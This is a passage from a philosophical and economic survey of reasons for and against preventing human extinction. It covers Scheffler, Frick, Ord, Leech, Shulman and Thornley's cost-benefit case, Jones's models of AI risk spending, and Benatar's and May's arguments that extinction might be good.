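Greaves finds the reasons of interest "somewhat grotesque" if they are reasons of self-interest, because someone protecting the happiness of quadrillions of people would be doing so partly to feel better about his own life. Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in the survival of future people partly because they already matter to us. Greaves argues that reasons of interest then add nothing new. If Scheffler means that future people matter *to us*, he is repeating his reasons of love and valuation,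 and if he means simply that they matter, he is giving the broadly utilitarian account. She thinks he has exaggerated how much he disagrees with that account, because a utilitarian can also love humanity, enjoy working for its future and avoid talk of duty.

She may be right about what ultimately justifies the concern, but the difference between the two accounts still matters for motives. A person who is neutral about adding happy lives can't rely on the utilitarian account, but may still hate the thought of the last choir. The total view also favours replacing humanity with a slightly happier species, while the conservative disposition counts against it.

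Meijers and Wolters worry that reasons of this kind are too weak. Rich people probably have some non-moral reasons to end global poverty, but these look trivial compared with the harm poverty does to the poor. The reviewers also suggest a way to strengthen Scheffler's case. If justice requires us to protect each other's ability to lead the lives we value, and the prospect of extinction would destroy that ability, then we owe it to our contemporaries to keep humanity going.

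It is also unclear what people who love humanity love. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns (2024) observes that people often talk as if humanity were "some corporate entity" separate from the humans who make it up. If they meant only the biological species, a few thousand people without language, music or memory would satisfy them. More plausibly, they love the species together with the culture and personal meanings it has sustained through its history.

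Loving humanity in this richer sense gives a person reason to want later generations to carry it on, but it isn't direct concern for each person in those generations. A society might produce magnificent art while most of its people toiled in misery. Scheffler would object to that society, since he wants future people to live in conditions that let them flourish. But the natural objection is that such a society is terrible for the people who toil. That objection comes from compassion for them, and someone can love a culture without feeling that compassion.

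### Humanity's final value

Johann Frick, a philosopher then at Princeton, thinks the attachments Scheffler describes can't explain all of our concern, because they fade over the centuries and we still think it right to guard against threats in the distant future. A Londoner may feel nothing for the songs people will sing in the year 3500, but if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth that year, she would still think humanity should deflect it. Scheffler can partly answer this, since he accepts that there are also weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment, but this brings him close to Frick's view.

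Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He compares it with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Responding appropriately to such things includes being disposed to make sure they survive. This differs from wanting as many happy lives as possible. Someone who treasures the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, but doesn't need it to have as many speakers as possible.

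Some good things don't need to be preserved. In a note, Frick credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with pointing out that nobody has to keep a concert going. People savour a concert, whereas they cherish a language or a person. Bramble, who saw nothing to regret in a contented last generation that had accomplished everything, seems to treat humanity as more like a concert, while Frick's argument requires it to be more like a language.

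Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just to survive, and he thinks the reason to preserve it would disappear or be outweighed if our descendants' lives were not worth living. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how the value of humanity could weigh against the welfare of its members. He imagines a case in which humanity could continue only if every future life were miserable. Almost anyone would then prefer extinction, at least if the last generation died peacefully of old age, so humanity's final value must have a limit.

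To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that 1,000 people will live in the future, each with a life that is either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). With 500 of each, welfare sums to zero, and any final value, however small, makes survival better than extinction. If one of the good lives becomes a bad one, the sum falls to −2.

If survival is no longer better, humanity's final value is at most 2, the gap between one barely good life and one barely bad one, which is tiny for something supposedly so precious. If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some lower number of good lives. A final value of 100 puts that turning point at 450 good lives, and 300 puts it at 350. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose. He says the problem disappears if only welfare counts, because survival is then better whenever total welfare is positive.

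A defender could say that some of these outcomes are only roughly comparable with extinction. Neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius, and one more physics paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. But a future with enough bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, and the point where that becomes true is just as hard to locate.

Fanciullo concedes that none of this proves final value to be an illusion, because a turning point could exist without anyone knowing where it is. Many values raise the same difficulty. Nobody can say how many broken arms saving Chartres Cathedral from a fire would justify, yet few people conclude that the cathedral has no value beyond the pleasure it gives. Even a simple sum of welfare depends on disputed judgements, such as how much friendship makes up for chronic pain within one life. The argument is more troubling for anyone who has to set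 a budget, because Frick deliberately takes no position on how weighty his reasons are. Someone who accepts them has grounds to protect humanity but no guidance on whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on it.

### Ord's debt to the past

In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives three further reasons for reducing existential risk that don't rest on the welfare of future people. One concerns the past and draws on Edmund Burke's picture of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. We can't repay our ancestors for what they built, but we can pass it on. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, whose argument Fanciullo also discusses, go further and claim that letting humanity die out would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for its long-term future. This probably covers fewer of the dead than it first appears to, since a farmer who drained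 a marsh for his grandchildren got what he worked for even if no one is alive in 2200.

Ord also attributes virtues and vices to humanity as a whole. We would call a man reckless if he repeatedly risked his life for small conveniences, and Ord thinks a civilisation that gambles with its entire future similarly lacks prudence and patience. This view criticises the present, but only for how humanity handles danger.

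His remaining ground is cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, human beings may be the only ones who can understand the universe or act for moral reasons, and our extinction would end both. Nobody knows whether we are alone, so this ground is more speculative than the other two.

Longtermists usually argue from the number and welfare of future people, but a person can also make the long-term future a priority for the sake of the dead. Ord prefers to use "longtermist" broadly, and is inclined to count anyone who is deeply moved by Burke's partnership and doesn't want to belong to the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000.

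### Almost any value needs a world

In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), Gavin Leech argues that almost any value gives the person who holds it a reason to reduce existential risk. Leech imagines someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She could spend her days in galleries or earn money to support painters, but there will be no art if everybody is dead, so she has a reason to reduce existential risk. Leech applies the same reasoning to a list of candidate values borrowed from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, which runs from abundance to wisdom and includes punctuality, envy and crime.

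So far this shows only that extinction would be bad by the art lover's standards. To make preventing it her top priority, Leech adds that extinction must be fairly likely fairly soon and that people must be able to do something about it. He also assumes that she cares about promoting art in the future, and he finds it implausible that one lifetime of direct support could outweigh all the art still to come. He puts his confidence in the whole argument at 70%, and lists the people who can ignore it:

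- People who are well over 99% sure that nothing can affect the chance of extinction.
- Egoists, although Leech notes that Scheffler thinks even they have to care.
- People who put those close to them ahead of any number of distant others.
- Nihilists, who think that nothing is morally good or bad.
- People who aim to honour values in their own conduct, and not to promote them in the world. A pacifist of this kind refuses to fight even if one small war would prevent ten others. Leech includes Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers.
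- People who think life is generally bad, including antinatalists, who hold that bringing new people into existence is wrong, and people who think humanity does more harm than good.
- People who give priority to preventing s-risks, the risks of a future with suffering on an astronomical scale.
- People who reject the use of probabilities and expected value in moral decisions.
- People who think that once there is enough of a good thing, having more of it has no moral importance.

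The exemption for religious believers may be too broad. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener argues that Christian ethics in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas treats reducing existential risk as extremely important, for its own reasons. Leech also considered exempting people who care only about those already alive, but decided that they probably have to act too if the chance of extinction within 80 years is high enough, perhaps 1%.

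One reader of Leech's post objected that extinction would also end pain, cruelty and racism, so anyone who cares most about eliminating one of these has a reason to welcome it. Leech replied that hardly anybody has that as their primary value. The reader thought that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good, and that the real question is how to weigh the two. Leech's art lover can avoid that question because she cares about only one thing. Most people want both to preserve music and to end cruelty, and the argument gives them a reason to favour survival only if they expect the good to outweigh the bad.

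## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case: saving people alive today

Someone who cares nothing for later generations may still not want to die in a nuclear war. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes to protect people alive today, even if future generations don't matter. They use the same cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

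### A 1% chance of dying

Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least five billion people. Nothing like that has ever happened, so they rely mainly on published estimates, especially Ord's. For the next 100 years, he puts the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

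0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

That leaves a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85% a decade if every decade is equally dangerous. In a world of fewer than nine billion people, a catastrophe that kills five billion kills at least five people in every nine. Each American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

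These inputs could be too high or too low. Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could include an AI takeover that left most people alive and so killed fewer than five billion. But his 3% for pandemics leaves out any plague that kills billions but from which humanity recovers. The nuclear figure assumes that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world, which some scientists doubt. Shulman expects a milder famine than the estimate he and Thornley cite, though both still expect billions of deaths. They also accept that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away.

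### What a life is worth in Washington

Government economists estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, then together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. That total is the value of a statistical life, which is not a price on any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

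The measures Shulman and Thornley propose include prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They would also take American missiles off hair-trigger alert and fund research on AI safety. They put the cost at $319.6 billion over ten years and round it up to "less than $400 billion". In return, they expect the risk of a global catastrophe this decade to fall by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

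0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if the whole reduction came at the end of the decade and the government paid all the costs at the start. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years are worth $517 billion. So the measures pass the cost-benefit test with the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, even without counting benefits to people outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

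The least certain number is the cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit the evidence about our own, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure works. This cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is more than a quarter of that risk, which looks ambitious given that AI accounts for over half the risk but only about $10 billion of the budget.

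### What voters would accept

Counting the future lives Bostrom expects would justify spending far more than this, which Shulman and Thornley consider a defect in an argument addressed to democratic governments. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive now. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, and build underground colonies whose residents would live in permanent isolation so that they could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care, parks and sport. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people missed out on cures for diseases. Most voters would come to oppose these policies, and Shulman and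 Thornley think it would be wrong to impose them despite that opposition.

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Many of the best ways to save lives now are also among the best ways to prevent extinction, and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an existential catastrophe follows if it does. The existential risk from this source is then 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and a detection network might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

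Made-up numbers can't show how close the two policies would be, though. Refuges are an awkward case because a well-stocked bunker would save hardly anyone alive today, but its occupants might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but they should commit to respecting the public's limit.

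This justifies a policy, but it doesn't explain why anyone would work for it. A woman who spends her career campaigning for pandemic defences bears much of the burden but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley say that although a safer world is in many people's self-interest, it is in few people's self-interest to work for one. They expect the campaigning to be done by people willing to make sacrifices for others. So someone who devotes her life to these defences for the sake of people alive today probably has to care about strangers.

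### People with good lives have more to lose

A death costs more when the life it ends is a good one. Economists measure the value of a year of life with the ratio

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the well-being she gets from living that year, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. Being dead counts as zero. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the year's value into dollars, and dividing again by c converts it into years of consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for the average American. Jones starts from a value of $10 million for a life with 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000.

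The ratio usually rises with income, because each extra purchase adds less to a rich person's life than to a poor person's. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) observes that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but we do need more years in which to enjoy the things we have. A standard formula for well-being is

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū sets how good life is compared with death. The ratio is then

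v(c) = ū · c<sup>γ−1</sup> + 1 / (1 − γ)

When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the power and v(c) = ū + log c. If the ratio is 6 at today's average consumption, it changes as follows:

| γ | Half of today's consumption | Today's consumption | Twice today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6 | 25.5 |

With γ at 2, doubling a person's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption at the original level to 13 years at the doubled level. The ratio needn't rise if γ is below 1, but economists mostly use values of 1 or more.

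Better friendships or better health would make a year more worth living at the same level of consumption, which raises ū and the ratio. But someone who finds her life no better than death has a u(c) of zero, so on this measure she gains nothing for herself from preventing a catastrophe. Pessimism about the present therefore undermines the self-interested form of this motive, but expecting bad times after everyone now alive has died does not. The ratio also measures what people would pay, and poor people have less to pay with, which doesn't mean that their deaths matter less.

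### Gambling on longer lives

Jones uses the ratio to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In his example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as the ratio, v(c), is below 10% ÷ 1% = 10. With γ at 1, the ratio takes 40 years to climb from 6 to 10, and by then consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If each year carries a 2% risk, the limit is 5, and society shouldn't start because the ratio is already above that. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off.

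In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and Jones asks how high it could be before AI stopped being worth it. With γ at 2, the limit is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29%. Jones reasons that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk matters. A person who loves life may therefore want to accept the risk of a technology that could greatly extend it.

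Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different. Parfit's argument explains why extinction would be worse, but someone who counts only present people can't use it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His benchmark is Covid. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and at the best split

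s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the share is a little under 2%.

His main estimate is much higher. He assumes that the risk ten years from now is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, people who placed no value on future generations would spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. People who also cared about as many future people as are alive today would spend 29.5%.

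With GDP at $85,000 per person, 15.8% is about $13,400 per American per year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about $120. Nobody knows how much such spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about this and about the level of risk. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The selfish person in his model also represents a whole society acting together. A single selfish person who gave up 15.8% of her own income would barely change her chance of survival.

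### Who could object to extinction?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay to stay alive, but it doesn't settle whether causing extinction would wrong anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon, addresses this question in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). On this view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They must object on behalf of individuals, not on the basis of a total across people.

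Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make extinction wrong: people who could have lived would never be born, intelligent life and civilisation would disappear, people alive at the time might suffer pain or an early death, and they might suffer psychologically from knowing the end was coming. She argues that only the last two give anyone grounds to object, because someone who never exists has no complaint and civilisation isn't a person.

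A nuclear war is plainly wrong on her account, because nearly everyone it killed could object. The dismay that Scheffler expects in an infertile world would also count, because it harms the people who feel it. But her account, like person-affecting views, implies that nobody does wrong if everyone freely takes Temkin's pill. Some readers will think this verdict refutes the theory, while others will welcome a way to condemn nuclear war without first settling population ethics.

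Contractualists are usually wary of adding up many people's small benefits to outweigh one person's large loss, so they might distrust Shulman and Thornley's totals. But the benefit also exceeds the cost for the average American considered alone. The measures cost about $1,200 per American, and the cut in each person's risk is worth about $1,960 on the same cautious assumptions. Someone on a low income could reasonably object to paying $1,200, but the government could charge richer people more.

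### Bed nets again

If the danger is this close, campaigners may not need to mention future generations. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, argues in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that they usually shouldn't when they talk to people who aren't philosophers. He points out that AI, pandemics or nuclear war might kill "you and everyone you know", which he thinks is more persuasive than asking people to care about the year 30,000. He also thinks longtermism rarely changes what anyone should do in practice.

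Alexander grants that it would matter in a choice like the Uehiro Centre's, between certain help for people now and a small chance of averting a nuclear war, but he says he had to invent numbers to produce a disagreement. He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives, which charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save for about $30 million. He doubts that longtermists are asking for $30 million to reduce existential risk by only one in a million, because that much money could probably reduce it far more.

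*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), a post on the same forum, challenges that last step. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million cut in risk is the same rate as paying $3 billion for a cut of one in 10,000. One proposed fund aimed to buy the larger cut for between $100 million and $1 billion, so Alexander's supposedly absurd price is only three times the upper end. The post roughly estimates the cost of saving one present life at $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through pandemic prevention, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through charities that distribute bed nets. It puts animal welfare work at $450 for the equivalent of one human life.

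AI safety is the cheapest, but the estimate assumes that $3 billion would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%. The pandemic figure was $104,000 when based on a published estimate that its authors called conservative, and it fell a hundredfold when a guess at a more optimistic estimate was used instead. Existential risk is a reasonable cause for someone who cares only about people alive today, but these figures could be so far off that it doesn't clearly come first.

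Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the cost with different benchmarks. If everyone on Earth would die in the catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley's measures would save present lives for about $9,000 each, assuming that $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. That is very good value for a government that values a life at $11.8 million. But a donor who can save someone from malaria for $4,500 would do better to buy bed nets, as Thornley himself has noted. Another participant in that discussion replied that if a project as expensive as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save present lives for $325 each. A newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the break-even price at $234 billion per percentage point. Anyone who believes the risk can be cut for less than that should prefer funding this work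 to buying bed nets, at least until the best projects have all the money they need.

Alexander replied that ordinary people don't choose this way. He argued that people offered a choice between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't compare the costs. He is surely right, but he also admitted that his own longtermism rests on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths, and relying on that feeling means he is no longer counting only present people.

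The philosopher William MacAskill has a different worry about recruiting people through fear for their own lives. They might drop the cause if AI progress slowed and the danger fell. Or they might realize how much a successful AI could do for them, perhaps making them immortal, and try to speed up its development. Jones's second model makes this worry look reasonable, since people who expected AI to halve their death rate could accept a risk of extinction above 25%.

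### How high does the risk have to be?

This motive depends on the danger being fairly high within the lifetimes of people alive today, whereas Bostrom's arithmetic can justify working on even a tiny risk. Informed people disagree enormously about how high the danger is. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The sample probably leans toward high estimates, because the participants were leaders and thinkers in the field, and people who consider the danger small seldom build careers on it. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. One participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

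In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100, while the participating experts gave 6%. They made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures reflect opinion at that time. Even without the lowest and highest 5% of answers, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

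A 25% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the decades, is about 3.8% a decade. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-percentage-point cut would remove less than 3% of a decade's risk. A 1% risk by 2100 is only about 0.13% a decade, so the same cut would have to remove three-quarters of it, and it is hard to believe that $400 billion would do that. Jones's model is also sensitive to the assumed level of risk. If he lowers the risk from AI from 1% to 0.1% and keeps his other main assumptions, the best amount to spend is nothing.

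Forecasts of mass death fit this motive better than forecasts of extinction alone. For people alive today, a war that killed five billion and left survivors would be more than half as bad as one that killed everyone. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9%, nine times their figure for extinction. Shulman and Thornley report that in 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100.

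The case for pandemic defences doesn't depend on forecasts of that kind. Pandemics as bad as Covid have struck about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost less than that, so the government should pay for them even if it is sure that no pandemic could threaten humanity's survival.

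## Benatar's argument: when a low view of life counts against survival

All the motives so far depend on the view that something in human life is worth keeping. David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out. Antinatalist ideas like his are very old and belong to the tradition of philosophical pessimism. The chorus in Sophocles' *Oedipus at Colonus* sings that it is best never to have been born, Ecclesiastes ranks those who have not yet lived above both the living and the dead, and Schopenhauer asked whether the human race would continue if people used reason alone to decide whether to have children.

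Sullivan-Bissett explains in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that Benatar has two arguments. The first rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, and the second on the claim that our lives are of appalling quality. Only the second requires a low view of how people's lives actually go.

### Pain, pleasure and people who never exist

Benatar compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does:

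| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses out on it |

Benatar thinks never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain and no disadvantage, because the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. The amounts of pain and pleasure make no difference, so one headache in eighty blissful years would be enough to make coming into existence a harm. When he calls the absence of pain good, he means only that it is better than its presence would have been for the person concerned, not that people who never exist enjoy anything.

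A cheerful person could accept this argument. As Roberts (2025) points out in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, the antinatalist thinks extinction is obligatory even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

Benatar supports the asymmetry by showing that it explains four common judgments. Most people think we have a duty not to create someone who will be miserable, but no duty to create someone who will be happy. It sounds odd to say you had a child for the child's own benefit, but not to say you refrained because the child would have suffered. People can regret having a child who suffers, for that child's sake, but they can't regret not having a happy child for the sake of a child who never existed. And we are sad about people who suffer far away, but not about the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited planets.

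Critics have other explanations. Rivka Weinberg suggests that only people who exist at some time have interests, so a miserable child has a complaint, but a happy child who never exists does not. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones. When people keep these duties, creating a happy child benefits someone who exists, while avoiding a miserable one benefits nobody who exists. Her principle no longer favours one duty over the other once both comparisons count.

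Elizabeth Harman thinks our reasons not to cause suffering are much stronger than our reasons to cause pleasure. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why we have a far stronger reason to give decades of happiness to someone who exists than to create someone who would enjoy them.

Another option is to say that the absence of pleasure is bad even when it deprives nobody. Benatar thinks people would then have a duty to create happy children and would have to regret empty planets. These implications look less troubling given Chappell's point about kidneys, since a reason to create good lives needn't be a duty. Carlsmith would give up a walk to create Michael, so he could probably accept some regret about the planets.

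The argument also has a gap, even for someone who accepts everything in the table. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines two possible lives for a man called Csaba, each with two periods. In the first life, he has a well-being of 1 in each period and never suffers. In the second, he has 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. But the life with 5 and −1 is surely better for Csaba than the life with 1 and 1, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would seem to have to say that pain at one time is never worth enduring for greater happiness at another, even when the pain is a miserable flight and the happiness is the best holiday of someone's life.

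Mogensen traces the mistake to the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Draper rejects the same step for a different reason. On Draper's account, a person's pain is bad whether or not she ever exists, but her pleasure has value only if she does. Her happy life is therefore better than her never existing by the values that apply if she exists, but worse by the values that apply if she doesn't. Neither set of values takes priority, so nobody can rank the two outcomes.

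These replies remove Benatar's reason to want extinction but don't give a reason to prevent it. In another of Mogensen's examples, Afryea lives alone with a well-being of 5. If Beom-seok also exists, either she has 6 and he has 1, or both have 5. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people thinks that 5 each is no better than Afryea alone. But 5 each is better than 6 and 1, because well-being is equal and the total is higher. So 6 and 1 can't be better than Afryea alone, even though his life is worth living, and adding this supposedly neutral life has cancelled out her gain. In the same way, neutral lives might cancel out the value of any art or knowledge that a surviving humanity produced.

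### Can people judge their own lives?

Benatar's pessimistic argument is that even the best lives are very bad, and that people fail to notice because of a natural bias towards optimism. Most people say they are happy. The philosopher Saul Smilansky counts this as strong evidence that they are, just as a sincere report of pain is strong evidence of pain. Benatar agrees that nobody can be mistaken about feeling pleasure or pain right now, but he thinks people can be wrong about how well their lives are going.

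Smilansky adds that people report more happiness in the countries where one would expect it. Benatar answers that this could happen even if everyone exaggerated. If everyone added 2 points on a ten-point scale, people in a country where lives are really a 3 would report 5, people in a country where lives are really a 6 would report 8, and the happier country would still rank higher.

Benatar is right that sensible differences between countries' ratings don't rule out a universal bias. But those differences don't show how large the bias is, and a life rated 8 that should be rated 6 may still be good. An ordinary ten-point scale also doesn't mark the level at which a life is no better than none, so the ratings can't settle the question for either side. Given what Benatar concedes about present pleasure and pain, researchers could avoid part of the problem by asking people how they feel at random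 moments, though well-being may involve more than feelings.

Benatar also measures lives against perfection. People value health, understanding and long life, but they fall ill, understand little and usually die before they are 100. When Brooke Trisel objects that perfection is the wrong standard, Benatar compares using it to marking a student's work out of 100, which still allows the examiner to set a lower pass mark. But an essay that gets 60 is far from perfect and still much better than a blank page, and the same could be true of a life. Benatar suggests that starting a life is harmless only if the life would be perfect, but this claim depends on the asymmetry, not on how bad lives are.

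Smilansky also points out that few people kill themselves. Benatar replies that evolution has given people a strong attachment to life, that people who overrate their lives will cling to them, and that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing. These replies are fair, and they make the rarity of suicide weak evidence that life is good. Benatar is most persuasive about the worst things that happen to people. For most of human history the pain of kidney stones did nobody any good, and every new child runs some risk of a horrible fate. Anyone deciding whether to have children should take this seriously, but it doesn't show that the average life is bad.

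### Better sooner, but not by killing

If every new life is a serious harm, the right number of new people is zero. Benatar calculates that if a couple have three children, and their descendants do the same, they will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. He expects the last people to suffer whenever humanity goes extinct. Postponing extinction only adds the suffering of the generations in between, so he concludes that earlier extinction would be better. He finds a strange optimism in the fact that one day there will be no people.

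Benatar accepts that the last generation would have a bleak time, with nobody young enough to grow crops, run hospitals or bury the dead. A gradual decline, for example with births at about 75% of the replacement rate, might be better if the extra children prevented more harm than they suffered. He isn't sure that they would. Some people would also object to creating anyone merely to make other people's lives easier.

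The loss of reason and morality troubles Benatar less. He suspects that humans value a world with rational beings in it because they are rational themselves. He asks whether the world is better for having six-legged animals, and whether seven-legged ones would improve it further.

Benatar wants humanity to die out by no longer having children. He rejects killing, which cuts lives short and usually wrongs the victims. He also denies that suicide is the best choice for most people, because someone who already exists has an interest in continuing to live. For example, he thinks a missing limb could be a reason not to start a life, but not a reason to end one. He thinks that, at least for now, people should have a legal right to decide whether to have children.

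### May on what humans do to animals

Someone might think human lives are good and still believe the world would be better without humans, because of what they do to other creatures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the asymmetry argument "philanthropic" and notes that Benatar has also offered a "misanthropic" one. The philosopher Todd May discusses how humans treat animals in his *New York Times* essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018).

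May says that humans devastate the lives of other animals through climate change, encroachment on ecosystems, and factory farming, which creates many millions of animals for lives of misery. If that were all, he thinks, human extinction would simply be a good thing. But humans also create art, do science and wonder at the world in ways foreign to most other animals. May thinks the end of these activities would be a loss to the world even if nobody remained to regret it.

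To compare the two sides, he asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. Likewise, if rescuers could save either several people in the Louvre or the art on its walls, hardly anyone would seriously consider saving the art. So art and science can't outweigh the suffering that people inflict on so many animals, unless animals matter enormously less than humans do.

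May concludes that extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He compares humanity to a tragic character who does wrong but still has our sympathy. Because the question is complex, he is not certain that extinction would be good, but he thinks it a real possibility and finds that disturbing. He doesn't ask people now alive to die for the animals' sake, because those people would suffer and have much to lose, whereas people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice.

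His comparison leaves out the happiness of future people, which makes sense for someone who is neutral about adding happy lives. A believer in the total view would count that happiness, and it might be enormous. May also grants that nature is cruel, and wild animals would go on suffering without us. Mogensen raises the possibility that human lives displace far more non-human ones. If most wild animals have bad lives, human extinction could increase total suffering.

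*Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018) asks why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world. May sees no reason to think they will stop any time soon, so his case depends partly on a forecast. Someone who is equally angry about factory farming but expects people to abolish it can campaign against it and still want humanity to survive.

### What is left for a pessimist

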